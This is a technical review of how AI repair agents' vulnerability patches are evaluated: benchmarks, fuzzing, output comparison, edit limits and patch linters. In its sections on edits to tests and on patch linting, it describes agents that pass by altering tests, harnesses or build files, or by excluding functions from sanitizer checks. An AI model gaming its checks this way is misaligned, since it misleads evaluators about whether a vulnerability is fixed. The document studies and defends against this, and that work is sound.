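The score combines different kinds of evidence. Each kind has a weight that depends on the type of error. In the paper's example of a use-after-free, appearing on the free stack is worth 0.90, the crash stack 0.85 and the allocation stack 0.65. Kumushi groups evidence about the same event into a family, so the free and allocation stacks belong together. The score for family *f* is

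*s*_f = min(*c*_f, *w*₁ + *α*(*w*₂ + *w*₃ + …)),

where *w*₁ is the largest weight, *α* (0.25 in the example) discounts the others, and *c*_f is a cap. The overall score is

*s* = 1 − ∏(1 − *s*_f).

The function `do_close` appears on all three stacks. Its allocation-family score is 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.65, capped at 0.95, and its crash-stack family score is 0.85, so its overall score is 1 − 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.9925. A function that appears only on the free stack scores 0.90, compared with 0.85 for one that appears only on the crash stack, so a function can outrank the crash site without being on the crash stack. A function that appears in both families scores higher than it would from either alone.

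The agent receives the sanitizer report, the 20 functions, and instructions on what makes a good fix. Its first choice should be to repair missing error handling, its second to add validation where bad data enters, and its last resort to add a guard at the crash site. The agent is also told to explore the code before editing and never to enlarge a buffer as a fix.

The oracle is still the original reproducer plus the regression tests. The agent's instructions are to stop at the first patch that passes and not to try to improve it. The verifier does not replay the other crashing inputs, even though Kumushi has them from the first step.

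Wang and colleagues tested four systems on PatchAgent's 178 vulnerabilities, all with GPT-5.2. They then fuzzed for 12 hours per bug to look for variant inputs that the patches missed, and asked human raters to judge the Kumushi and Codex patches that survived.

| System | Passed replay and regression tests | Also stopped every variant input | Judged root-cause fixes | Mean model cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
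| PatchAgent | 154 | 128 | n/a | $0.16 |
| LoopRepair | 5 | 4 | n/a | $0.30 |
| Codex | 174 | 153 | 119 | $0.86 |
| Kumushi | 175 | 152 | 129 | $4.02 |

The paper's conclusion gives Kumushi's plausible-patch rate as over 90%, but the 152 plausible patches in the table work out to 85.4%. LoopRepair depends on the symbolic-execution tool KLEE, which produced usable output for only five of the bugs.

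Kumushi and Codex are level on the automatic checks. Three graduate students in software security rated each patch without knowing which system had written it. They judged 84.9% of Kumushi's surviving patches and 77.8% of Codex's to be root-cause fixes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Codex wrote more guards at the crash site (13 versus 7), while Kumushi more often rejected bad input where it entered the program (12 versus 4).

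The raters also compared the two patches for the 144 bugs where both had survived. They preferred Kumushi's for 68 and Codex's for 39, and called the rest equal. The difference was significant (*p* = 0.0065), but it doesn't only reflect which patches fixed the root cause. When both patches fixed the flaw, the raters chose the more precise one or, if they were equally precise, the one with fewer unrelated edits. The evidence that Kumushi writes better patches is therefore stronger than the evidence that it finds more root causes.

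It's also unclear how much the ranking contributed. Codex got neither the ranked functions nor the instructions about good fixes, and Wang and colleagues report no ablation that removes one and keeps the other. This matters because the instructions take almost no time to add, while the ranking needs 12 hours of fuzzing per bug.

### What the agents did with the extra evidence

The paper's case studies suggest how the ranking could help. In one bug, in the audio library libsndfile, a malformed file declares a block size that doesn't match its number of channels, and the decoding loop overruns a buffer. Codex correctly worked out that the code should check that part of the block size is divisible by four times the number of channels. After reading more of the surrounding code, it dropped most of that check and put bounds checks inside the loop instead. Kumushi ranked the function that reads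 the file's header first, and its agent added the missing check there.

Codex may have settled for an easier edit here. Wang and colleagues instead blame distraction by irrelevant code, and the transcript fits either explanation.

The agents Codex and Kumushi patched the same part of the same function to fix a libxml2 bug. When the parser stops on an error, it leaves its cursor at the start of a one-byte string, and a later line moves the cursor back by one, out of the string. Codex's patch checks whether the parser has reached its end-of-file state. Kumushi's patch limits the backward step so that the cursor can't pass the start in any parser state. The raters called only Kumushi's patch a root-cause fix, so comparing edit locations would not have distinguished the two patches.

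The third case, another compiler bug in mruby, had the opposite result. The compiler replaces a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after setting a jump's target. The jump then lands in the middle of an instruction, and the virtual machine runs data as code. Kumushi added a guard against the bad read in the virtual machine, much as the agent had done for CVE-2022-1276. Its evidence could not link the crash to the compiler because the two are connected only through the bytecode, which the static analysis can't follow. Codex wrote a disassembler, found that the jump was off by one byte, and added the missing condition to the compiler.

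Other recent systems use different kinds of evidence. *KernelDiag* (2026) works backwards from Linux kernel crashes to the earliest point where the state becomes invalid, and accepts a function as the root cause only if the agent can explain how that function's logic led to the crash. *AgenticRepair* (2026) gives its model the project's commit history. In one PHP bug, two functions borrowed a pointer to a name that another part of the program would later release. Earlier commits helped explain this inconsistency, and the patch made each function keep its own reference. The developers' own paper describes this as a root-cause fix that only AgenticRepair produced.

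### A guard as a stopgap

Sometimes a guard at the crash site is what a maintainer wants, at least for a while. Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMechanic*, point out that fuzzers find bugs faster than developers can fix them, and that a known flaw stays exploitable in the meantime. A model that may edit anything can break anything, so they restrict it to one kind of edit, an `if` statement immediately before the bad access:

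```c
if (p < start || p + sizeof(*p) > end)
    exit(0);
```

Here `p`, `start` and `end` are byte addresses. The condition is essentially ExtractFix's crash-free constraint for an out-of-bounds access, but CodeMechanic predetermines both where to check it and how the program responds. If the access would fall outside the buffer, the program stops. An attacker can still make the program exit but can no longer use that access to corrupt memory.

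The hard part is finding source expressions for the three values. CodeMechanic runs the program in a debugger up to the crash. The model proposes an expression for the pointer, and CodeMechanic compares its value with the faulting address in the sanitizer report. The model then proposes expressions for the two ends of the buffer, and CodeMechanic compares their values with the memory region in the report. The model writes the guard only after these checks. If the guard doesn't compile, the model gets the error message and tries again.

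In one libxml2 crash, the failing line is `if (CUR == 0)`. One tool shows the model that `CUR` is shorthand for `*ctxt->input->cur`. Another tool removes the last part of that expression, searches for `ctxt->input` elsewhere, and finds `ctxt->input->base` and `ctxt->input->end`, the limits the guard needs.

Zheng and colleagues tested CodeMechanic on 101 out-of-bounds bugs from ARVO, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model for every system and five attempts per bug. They then audited the passing patches by hand. The false discovery rates below are calculated from their counts.

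| System | Stopped the reproducer | Acceptable on audit | Equivalent to the developers' fix | False discovery rate | Model cost, all 101 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 34 | 17 | 33% | $9.90 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 17 | 4 | 62% | $106.39 |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 23 | 5 | 36% | $7.92 |

"Acceptable" is a lower standard than correct. It includes guards that block the reported access but leave related problems unfixed, and a few patches that silently mishandle malformed input. Zheng and colleagues presumably ignored the exit itself when they classed patches as equivalent, since a library that returns an error behaves very differently from one that shuts down the program using it.

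Restricting the edit produced more usable patches, but a passing patch from CodeMechanic was only slightly more likely to be acceptable than one from PatchAgent. Most of CodeMechanic's failures came before it had a passing patch. In a typical single attempt, it found the pointer for 78 bugs and both ends of the buffer for 45, and 37 of those ended in a passing patch.

Even a one-line guard can be wrong and still pass the replay. In one case, CodeMechanic chose `s + i` as the end of the buffer for an access to `s[i]`. The address of `s[i]` is never below `s + i`, so the program exits every time it reaches the line, even on valid input. The replay can't detect this because an exit produces no sanitizer report. In another case, the guard contained a memory address copied from the debugger. The buffer may be at a different address on the next run, and the guard may then let the overflow through.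 Zheng and colleagues recommend that a person review any guard containing such constants.

CodeMechanic does not try to fix use-after-free bugs. A program can compare a pointer with a buffer's bounds, but it usually cannot check whether a block of memory is still allocated.

### When a guard is enough

For some bugs, the crash site is the right place for the fix. A fifth of the repairs in Sijwali and colleagues' table were within five lines of the crash, although some of those may only hide a symptom. The case is clearer for software that keeps untrusted components in sandboxes. An attacker who controls a sandboxed component can make it return any value, so the code outside has to check what it receives. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (2026) therefore tells its model to start with the function that uses the returned value, before considering functions that only pass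 it along.

How much harm a guard that exits the program does depends largely on whether the input that triggers it is valid. In the `read_tag` example, a tag longer than 16 bytes breaks the file format, so exiting before the overflow is only slightly worse than printing "bad length". In the `table_size` example, the program allocates one byte too few, so it always writes the end marker outside the table. A guard there would prevent the memory corruption, but it would also shut the program down on every valid file that requires an end marker.

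The guard must also cover every way the bad state can cause harm. For CVE-2022-1276, a bounds check on a single read could not do this.

A project that installs a guard as a stopgap needs to keep the original bug open. The reproducer will no longer trigger a sanitizer report, so a tracker that closes bugs by replaying their reproducers would mark this one as fixed. If the guard calls `exit(0)`, even a script that checks the program's exit code would record a success.

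## Added dynamic checks: variant inputs and output comparison

Besides replaying the crash, an evaluator can test a patched program by running it on more inputs or by comparing its results with those of a version known to be correct. Meta did both in AutoPatchBench, which it released in April 2025.

### AutoPatchBench

Meta selected 136 vulnerabilities from ARVO. It kept a bug only if the crash reproduced every time and fuzzing the developers' fixed version produced no new crashes. The second condition means that if a fuzzer later crashes the version a model patched, the patch probably caused the crash, not an unrelated bug.

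A patch that stops the reproducer from crashing the program goes through two more checks. First, Meta fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes, using the same test driver that found the original bug. Then a script runs the model's version and the developers' version on a varied set of fuzzed inputs and compares their internal state in a debugger.

The two patches may be in different functions, so the script compares the versions at a point where they ought to agree. To find that point, it collects the call stacks that lead to each edited function and finds the deepest function they share. It then compares the arguments, return values and local variables one level above that function. It runs each input three times and ignores any value that varies between runs.

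Meta reported the effect of each step for Llama 4 Maverick on a subset of 113 bugs whose root cause lies in a single function.

| Stage | Patches remaining |
|---|---|
| Built and stopped the reproducer | 73 |
| Survived ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
| Matched the developers' version in internal state | 12 |
| Security experts judged correct | 5 |

Fuzzing removed 29 patches, and the state comparison removed 32 of the 44 that remained. The experts reviewed all 44, agreed with all 32 rejections, and rejected seven more patches that had passed the comparison. So 39 of the 44 patches were wrong, most of them in ways that never crashed the program.

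These rates are weak evidence about current agents. Meta's generator could rewrite only one function from the crash stack, and for every model Meta tried, the share of bugs counted as repaired fell from around 60% to between 5% and 11% as checks were added. But the order of the losses is informative, because an evaluator who used only fuzzing would have gotten a very misleading score.

Meta doesn't explain why the seven wrong patches passed, though it lists some weaknesses in the comparison. If both versions time out, the script treats their behaviour as the same. In some tasks, the reproducer never reached the point where the script stops the developers' version, so there was no state to compare.

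The comparison can also reject a correct patch. In the earlier `table_size` example, the program needed `n + 1` bytes for its table and allocated `n`. Since `n` is at most 255, a patch that always allocates 256 bytes is as safe as one that allocates `n + 1`. Suppose `new_table` returned a structure that recorded the table's capacity. With `n` = 4, the capacity would be 256 in the first version and 5 in the second. The debugger would report a mismatch in every function that held the structure, even though both programs would produce the same output for every file.

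Shen and colleagues make this objection to AutoPatchBench, and their own benchmark compares only the program's final output. None of Meta's five correct patches failed the state comparison, but five are too few to estimate how often correct patches fail it.

### How PatchBench builds a task

PatchBench also starts from ARVO. Its 213 tasks come from 32 C and C++ projects, and Shen and colleagues prepared each one in five steps.

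1. **Choose a bug whose fix is off the crash stack.** They record the call stack when the reproducer first reaches the code that the developers changed, and again at the crash. If *F*_p and *F*_c are the sets of functions on the two stacks, the overlap is |*F*_p ∩ *F*_c| / |*F*_p ∪ *F*_c|. They require it to be at most one-half, which favours crashes that are late symptoms of an earlier mistake.
2. **Transplant the bug.** Reversing the developers' fix gives an edit that puts the flaw back. A binary search through the project's later history finds the newest version where this edit still applies and the reproducer still causes the same error.
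3. **Mutate the code around it.** Automatic tools rename variables, swap operands, restructure loops or move a condition into a new function. The old fix then no longer fits the code.
4. **Write a reference patch.** The researchers check by hand that the developers' fix addresses the root cause, strip out unrelated changes and adapt it to the mutated code. They drop the task if the original commit didn't fix the flaw, as with the Skia commit described earlier.
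5. **Confirm that the checks will work.** The project needs a working fuzzer and a unit-test suite, and the reference version must pass at least one of the tests.

Steps 2 and 3 are a response to the probable memorisation on SEC-bench mentioned earlier. The team's similarity score, DiffBLEU, compares the changed lines of two patches and the control flow and data flow around them. The team counts a score above 0.75 as probable memorisation. Across three agents, 25% of patches on average scored above 0.75, compared with 11% for the same models without an agent.

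On PatchBench, the share was at most 1.4% for each of the three agents. The mutated code can't be the whole reason, because about 40% of the patches scored zero, meaning they changed entirely different places from the reference patch. A low similarity score also doesn't rule out that a model remembered the idea behind an old fix and applied it to the renamed variables.

### Variant inputs and benign inputs

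Testing a patched program requires inputs that resemble the reproducer and inputs that don't crash. Shen and colleagues generate both by fuzzing the vulnerable version in two ways, for ten minutes each. ConcFuzz, a directed fuzzer, starts from the reproducer and follows its path through the program up to some branch, then diverges. The project's usual OSS-Fuzz engine then explores more widely.

The directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug, compared with 4 for the ordinary fuzzer, which favours code it hasn't reached yet.

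The researchers then run every input on both the vulnerable version and the reference version. Inputs that crash only the vulnerable version go into the crashing set, and those that cause no sanitizer error in either version go into the benign set. Inputs that crash both versions go into neither set, so a second bug in the program can't count against the patch.

A patch has to pass four checks:

- **Variant inputs.** Nothing in the crashing set may cause a sanitizer error. The program may either reject the input or process it safely.
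- **Sanitizer run on benign inputs.** Nothing in the benign set may cause a sanitizer error.
- **Output comparison.** For each benign input, the final output must match that of the reference version.
- **Unit tests.** The program must pass every project test that the reference version passes.

The first is the security condition, and the other three together form the semantic condition. To compare outputs, the researchers modify each test driver to record what the program produces, such as decoded values, parsed objects or file contents. They discard any input whose output varies across three runs of the reference version.

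They compare against the reference version because the vulnerable program may give a wrong answer even when it doesn't crash, as in the mruby bug described earlier. In that case, a correct patch has to change the answer.

The `read_tag` function from the earlier example shows which bad patches the first three checks reject. It reads a tag of `len` bytes into a 16-byte buffer, and the reproducer has `len` = 40. Suppose the fuzzers also supply a crashing file with `len` = 200 and a benign one with `len` = 12.

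| Patch | First check to reject it | Input that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Return if `len` is 40 | Variant inputs | `len` = 200 |
| Enlarge the buffer to 64 bytes | Variant inputs | `len` = 200 |
| Allocate `len` bytes instead of 16 | Sanitizer run on benign inputs | `len` = 12 |
| Reject `len` above 8 | Output comparison | `len` = 12 |
| Delete the copy | Output comparison | `len` = 12 |
| Exclude the function from sanitizer checks | None | None |

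Allocating `len` bytes is an easy mistake to make. The copy now fits whatever the tag's length, so no variant input can make it overflow the buffer. But a 12-byte tag fills its 12-byte buffer and leaves no room for the zero that ends a C string. The `printf` call can read up to 16 characters, so it reads past the end of the buffer, and this happens on ordinary files rather than the malformed ones that triggered the original overflow.

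The last patch passes because all the checks on crashing inputs depend on the sanitizer, and the benign file never overflows the buffer. A person reading the diff would spot the problem immediately.

Unit tests could reject any of these patches if someone had written a test for tags of the right length. PatchBench's unit tests may be stricter than the regression tests in other studies because PatchBench transplants each bug into a newer version of its project, whose test suite can include tests the developers added after the original fix. Shen and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

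### What the checks did to the scores

The agents received the sanitizer report and the original reproducer, but none of the fuzzed inputs. The table shows the highest-scoring general-purpose agents and one that scored well on replay alone.

| Agent and model | Stopped the reproducer | Met the security condition | Met the semantic condition | Met both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
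| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Mean of all 11 systems | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

(The mean for the security condition is calculated from the paper's figures.)

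On average, replaying only the reproducer made the systems look 1.83 times as successful as they were. That ratio comes from bugs that Shen and colleagues chose because the crash stack is a poor guide to the fix. On Le and colleagues' bugs, which were not selected this way, Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash about 1.5 times as often as they passed the maintainers' tests.

Replay was also a poor way to rank systems. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped the fourth-highest share of crashes but came eighth on tasks solved. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands stopped a share of crashes 18 points lower but solved about four more tasks under the stricter checks. That difference is too small to call Gemini the better model here.

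The variant inputs lowered the mean score by about 17 percentage points, and the semantic checks lowered it by another 21. When Shen and colleagues removed only the output comparison, the share of tasks solved rose by 8.1 points on average, ranging from 4.7 for RoboDuck to 11.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5. The additional patches accepted without this check had stopped every known crash and passed the unit tests, but gave a wrong result on a valid input.

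Most of the other semantic failures must have come from unit tests, since the systems passed the sanitizer run on benign inputs in 95.7% of tasks on average. The mean was 79.9% for unit tests and 75.5% for the output comparison. (Codex's figures don't quite fit together. With the output comparison removed, 69 of its tasks should still fail, but its listed failures on the other three checks come to at most 65.)

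Few patches therefore seem to introduce a new memory error, at least one that these inputs could reveal. Benign inputs are much more useful when the evaluator also knows what output the program should produce.

Raising the spending limit made little difference. Codex's small gain with a $25 limit, mentioned earlier, was already complete at $15. The $25 limit raised Claude Code from 56.8% to 58.2% and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%. At $25, no agent ran out of budget on more than 1.4% of the tasks.

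One would expect this when the agent's only test is the reproducer, since a larger budget doesn't give it another failing test to work on. That can't explain everything, though, because all 11 systems failed on 67 of the 213 tasks, and some of those may be too hard for current models.

Some bad patches passed even the full set of checks. The researchers read the accepted patches from two systems and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's left the root cause partly unfixed. Rejecting Codex's, about nine patches, would lower its score from 59% to 55%. The inputs never exercised the parts of the program that those patches had disturbed. The fuzzers ran on the vulnerable version, so they could not target code that an agent later added. Shen and colleagues suggest using symbolic or concolic execution to find inputs that reach both the agent's edit and the developers'.

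### Without a reference patch

PatchBench's semantic checks, like maintainer tests, depend on an existing fix. A new bug has no such fix, so the patched program can only be compared with the vulnerable one, and a correct patch sometimes has to change what the vulnerable program does.

In *DeepDiff*, Sarker and Lahiri (2026) measured how well this weaker comparison works. They treated the vulnerable program's behaviour as correct on every input that didn't crash it, and flagged a patch that behaved differently on any of those inputs.

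One example comes from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The function `new_file` converts a name to a number and uses the number as an array index without checking that it is in range. The conversion returns zero on success. A bad patch adds a range check but also reverses the test for success, so the function rejects every name that converts properly. The reproducer contains such a name, so the crash stops. The patch also passes the project's tests, but it has removed the feature. Any valid name reveals the problem, because the vulnerable program creates a file for it and the patched one doesn't.

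Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 385 patches that stopped the reproducer, of which 251 were wrong. Running benign inputs and checking only for crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the two programs' behaviour on benign inputs caught 64% but also flagged 18% of the correct patches.

Some false alarms come from fixes that change more than the crashing behavior. In another OpenSC bug, the program freed an object when a return code was zero, then used the freed object. The developers changed the condition so that the program frees the object only when the code is negative, and then returns an error. That fixed the crash but also changed what happens for negative codes, where the old version had continued without crashing. A tool that compares the two versions can report the difference, but a person has to decide whether the developers intended it.

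The choice of inputs mattered a great deal:

| Source of the benign inputs | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations of the reproducer | 10% | 6% |
| A model given the crash report and the patched code | 46% | 16% |
| A model that first looked for a way the patch might change behaviour | 64% | 18% |
| The same, with inputs pooled across all patches for a bug | 71% | 30% |

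Small changes to a crashing file evidently produce few ordinary files that reach the patched code. Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the inputs for the other three methods, could read the program and work out what a valid file needed.

Suppose 100 patches pass a replay and 40 of them are wrong. At these rates, the comparison would flag about 26 wrong patches and 11 correct ones. Of the 63 left, 14 would be wrong, so the false discovery rate would fall from 40% to about 23%. For each flagged patch, a reviewer would also get an input on which the behaviour changed.

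The tool might perform worse on real patches than it did in the experiment. The wrong patches there are developers' fixes with small deliberate mistakes, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one limit, and the correct ones are the developers' own fixes or close equivalents. The tool also compares the values that the program writes inside the affected function, so it has the same weakness as AutoPatchBench's state comparison: a correct patch with a different design could easily write different values. The experiment includes few such patches, so it gives little evidence of how often they cause false alarms.

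### SlicePatch: differences as feedback

SlicePatch compares the patched program with the vulnerable one during repair and returns any difference to the model. Wang and Meng built it for PHP web applications, which have no equivalent of AddressSanitizer and often no usable test suite (*Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*).

SlicePatch runs a vulnerable and a patched copy of the application. If a patch blocks the original attack, a fuzzer sends variations of the request to both copies for up to an hour. SlicePatch compares the status codes and page contents after removing timestamps and random tokens. It reports three kinds of failure to the model: an attack that still works, an error from the PHP interpreter, or a different response to a harmless request. The model then revises its patch.

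Wang and Meng tested SlicePatch on 96 known vulnerabilities, mostly SQL injections, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a request. Using GPT-5, it repaired 91 of them (94.8%) with the fuzzing stage and 80 (83.3%) without it. Fuzzing raised the cost per vulnerability from $0.21 to $0.46 because the extra failures it found led to more rounds of repair.

Seven models together produced 7,002 failed patches:

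| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The original attack still worked | 64.3% |
| A variation of the attack still worked | 8.5% |
| The patch caused a PHP error | 12.3% |
| A harmless request got a different response | 14.9% |

Replaying the attack would have missed more than a third of the bad patches, as Wang and Meng conclude, but a third of those caused PHP errors, many of which a much simpler test would catch. The count in the last row also depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o wrote 983 of the 1,046 patches that changed a harmless response, and GPT-5 wrote one. For GPT-5, the useful feedback came almost entirely from the 25 patches that left a variation of the attack open and the 26 that caused errors.

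The comparison rejected two correct patches because earlier requests had changed the database or permissions in only one of the two copies of the application. It also accepted a broken patch for Piwigo, a photo gallery. The patch had a syntax error in the login script, so the fuzzer spent the entire hour trying to log in and found nothing wrong. Wang and Meng corrected this by counting repeated login failures as a failed check.

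SlicePatch uses the same fuzzing to guide the model and to determine when to stop. This would normally make the final result less trustworthy, so Wang and Meng reviewed every successful patch by hand. The review supports their success rate, but it doesn't show that the feedback would be as safe for memory errors as for SQL injection, which has a standard fix that works for all inputs. With a buffer overflow, a model may just add one bounds check for each crashing file it sees.

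### Keeping some checks back

The oracle-reuse problem described earlier can arise with any test that guides a repair. Wu and colleagues' rule is that evaluators can keep such tests in the final regression suite but can't count them as unseen validation.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured the effect on 449 issues in Python projects. A model wrote a patch for each issue, and another tool used the same model to write a test from the issue's description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test on the first attempt, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For the other 220 issues, a loop then revised the patch, and sometimes the test, for up to 15 rounds.

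The loop produced 22 more passing patches, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall rate of wrong passing patches to 25.5%. The other eight passed the hidden tests, but one was for an issue that already had a correct patch before the loop began, and two other correct patches became wrong during revision. The net gain was only five issues.

The researchers then hid the test from the model and told it only whether its patch had passed. Of the 18 patches that passed, 13 were wrong. When they also removed the extra hints about the failure, 8 of the 14 passing patches were wrong. Hiding the test didn't solve the problem because the loop still kept any patch that passed.

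These were the 22 issues where the first patch had failed, so they were probably harder than average, and a high error rate is not surprising. Wu and colleagues also caution that the result applies to this particular loop and doesn't show that using tests during repair always makes patches worse. The study used older models and included no security bugs.

*ExecCritic* (2026) approaches the same problem differently, by assigning test writing and repair to separate agents. One agent writes tests without seeing the repair agent's work, and the tests stay fixed while the repair agent revises its patch, so it can't adjust a test to suit its code. The trained pair solved 72.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, 11.4 percentage points more than the original system without tests, though some of that gain came from the training. Hidden tests still determined the final score. The paper reports that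 bad tests made repairs worse.

An operator could show the agent only some of the fuzzed inputs for a crash and hold back the rest. A random split would be weak, because a directed fuzzer produces many inputs that take nearly the same path. If the agent has seen `read_tag` overflow with `len` = 200, a hidden file with `len` = 201 tests almost nothing new. The operator would do better to hold back inputs that crash at a different line or came from a different fuzzer, along with some benign inputs.

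If a patch fails on a held-back input and the operator sends the failure back to the agent, that input becomes part of the loop, and the next patch needs new held-back inputs. New crashing inputs are easy to produce, but new benign inputs take more work, because without a reference patch somebody has to supply the expected result.

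## Limits on what the agent may edit and read, and patch linting

An evaluator can rule out some bad patches without generating new inputs. It can restrict which files the agent changes, check the diff for suspicious edits, and keep the answer where the agent can't read it.

### Edits to the test itself

A repair loop often runs its tests on the same source tree that the agent edited. That tree may contain the project's test suite, the fuzzing harness (the small program that feeds an input to the code under test) and the build files that switch the sanitizer on. An agent that changes any of these can pass without fixing the bug, deliberately or by accident. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that four, including PatchAgent's, run existing tests on a tree where the agent may have altered or deleted them.

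Damage to a harness is easy to miss. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026), which covers the automatic repair of broken fuzzing builds, cautions that a passing build check doesn't show that the harness still covers the same code. In a crash-repair loop, any patch would look successful if the harness no longer reached the vulnerable function.

Instructing the agent is the weakest protection. In *ExploreRepair*, one agent writes its own reproducer as a test and is told not to weaken that test or add a special case for the test's input. The agent also saves its tests under recognisable paths, and as a mechanical safeguard, the harness leaves those paths out of the diff it submits for grading.

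Other systems limit the editing tools. Kumushi's agent, for example, can change source files only through its text-replacement tool. According to Wang and colleagues, each run starts from a fresh copy of the project with a recorded Git baseline, so the agent can't damage the original. A text-replacement tool can still alter a test unless it blocks edits to test files.

*SyzHarness* (2026) sets a tighter limit for a related task, in which a model writes harnesses for the Linux kernel fuzzer Syzkaller. The agent may edit only the blocks newly added for its harness, not the fuzzer's existing code. *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) instead enforces its limit after the repair, comparing the old and new code to confirm that only the regions involved in the vulnerability have changed.

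### Grading on a clean copy

A safer approach is to discard the agent's tree and grade only its diff:

1. Compare the agent's tree with the recorded baseline and extract the diff.
2. Leave out any tests that the agent added or changed. If the diff touches the harness, the build files or the sanitizer settings, hold it for review.
3. Apply the rest to a fresh checkout.
4. Build it with the evaluator's own flags, and run the evaluator's own copies of the harness, reproducer and tests.

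Step 2 treats build files differently from tests because some correct fixes need a build change, for example to compile a new source file. If the evaluator silently dropped that change, the build would fail and a correct patch would count as broken.

According to *PatchIsland*, teams in the AI Cyber Challenge submitted each patch as a diff, so nothing else an agent had done to its own container could affect the result. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar separation for security tasks, in which the agent writes and compiles code in its own container while a separate framework runs a private evaluator whose scripts and credentials the agent can't reach.

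Leaving out the agent's tests also protects correct patches. In the Fiber case described earlier, a correct patch failed because the agent had expanded `Test_Ctx_IsFromLocal` and imported Go's `net` package for it. The maintainers had renamed the same test, rewritten its body and added the same import. The evaluation script installed the maintainers' version with `git apply`, which requires the surrounding text to match. Two parts of their change no longer matched, so `git apply` rejected all of it.

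The agent had added regression tests, as instructed. Le and colleagues recommend that evaluators restore the original test files and, when reporting results, distinguish tests that couldn't be installed from tests that ran and failed. SWE-bench and its multi-language successor, two widely used benchmarks for coding agents, still apply their tests without handling such conflicts.

### Correct fixes that a narrow limit blocks

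Protecting the tests and harness rarely hinders a repair. Limits on editing the program's own code hinder repairs more, as with Martian, the Atlantis agent that may change only one function per patch.

One of Atlantis's best patches would break that limit. PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, could recurse forever if a document's page tree looped back on itself. The patch in *PatchIsland* adds a second version of the recursive function, which keeps a set of the nodes it has already visited, and makes the original function call it. PDFBox's maintainers adopted the same change, apart from one blank line.

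Limiting edits to the code around the crash can also stop an agent from fixing related bugs. In the shadowsocks JSON parser mentioned earlier, the code for reading `true` checked for three remaining characters when it needed four, and the code for `false` and `null` had the same mistake. Atlantis corrected all three in one patch, although the reproducer triggered only the first. A strict check for edits outside the crashing code would have flagged the other two corrections.

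Sometimes the sanitizer report names the wrong file. Mongoose, a networking library, has a build that combines many source files into one, and `#line` directives make the report refer to the originals. In the laboratory rerun of the contest, *SoK* found that agents patched the files in the report and missed the combined file. A rule confining edits to the reported files would have prevented the correct fix.

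### What a patch linter looks for

Grading a patch in a fresh checkout can't catch every attempt to silence the test. A patch can add the attribute that excludes a function from AddressSanitizer's checks, and because the attribute is in the program's own source, it carries over to the fresh checkout. A patch linter, a script that compares the diff with a list of suspicious edits, can find the attribute with a text search.

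The idea goes back to Tan and colleagues' anti-patterns for search-based repair. The table applies it to crash repair, using `read_tag`, `table_size` and other earlier examples. For each rule, the table shows a bad patch the rule would catch and a good one it would also flag.

| The rule flags | Bad patch caught | Good patch also flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A removed assertion | Deleting an assertion so that bad input can continue | Replacing an assertion with proper error handling |
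| A deleted block | Removing nDPI's code for TLS metadata | Removing a backdoor planted by the AIxCC organisers |
| A new early return | Rejecting valid calls to PHP's `range()` | The PDFBox fix, which returns when it meets a node again |
| A constant from the reproducer | Returning if `len` is 40 | Rejecting `len >= 17` when the reproducer's length happens to be 17 |
| A larger buffer | Enlarging the tag buffer to 64 bytes | Allocating `n + 1` bytes in `table_size` |
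| A new sanitizer exclusion | Switching off the checks for `read_tag` | A workaround for one of the sanitizer's rare false alarms |

The last rule is the safest to enforce automatically, because fixing a real memory error never requires a sanitizer exclusion, while the other rules flag edits that are often legitimate.

Two small diffs show how little the text of an edit can reveal. Suppose that a linter flags every removed call to `free`. In the first example, the sanitizer has reported a use of freed memory in `flush_log`:

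```diff
 void close_session(struct session *s) {
-    free(s->buf);
     flush_log(s);              // still reads s->buf
     free(s);
 }
```

This patch stops the crash, but the program now leaks a buffer whenever it closes a session. The right fix is to move the call below `flush_log`. In the second example, the sanitizer has reported a double free:

```diff
 int open_session(struct session *s) {
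     if (read_header(s) < 0) {
-        free(s->buf);
         goto fail;
     }
     return 0;
 fail:
     free(s->buf);
     return -1;
 }
```

The deletion is correct here because the code after `fail` frees the same buffer. Both patches remove the same line, so the linter flags both.

A more precise rule could check whether another `free` still releases the buffer on every path, which works for functions this short. In a large program, the other call may be in a different file and use a different name for the pointer, so the rule would need a full analysis of which code owns the memory. A leak check like PatchAgent's can distinguish these two patches by running them, if some input closes a session. *SoK* reports a real case in which a patch for systemd removed a call to `mfree`, passed every automatic test and introduced a memory leak.

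### Bad patches with nothing suspicious in them

Rules about a patch's form also miss many bad patches. In the `read_tag` example, a patch that rejects `len > 8` instead of `len > 16` is wrong, but a general rule can't detect the error without information about the file format. This gap is serious because about half of the failures that Shen and colleagues examined involved a narrow check near the crash. A linter that flagged every check near the crash would also flag many of the developers' own fixes.

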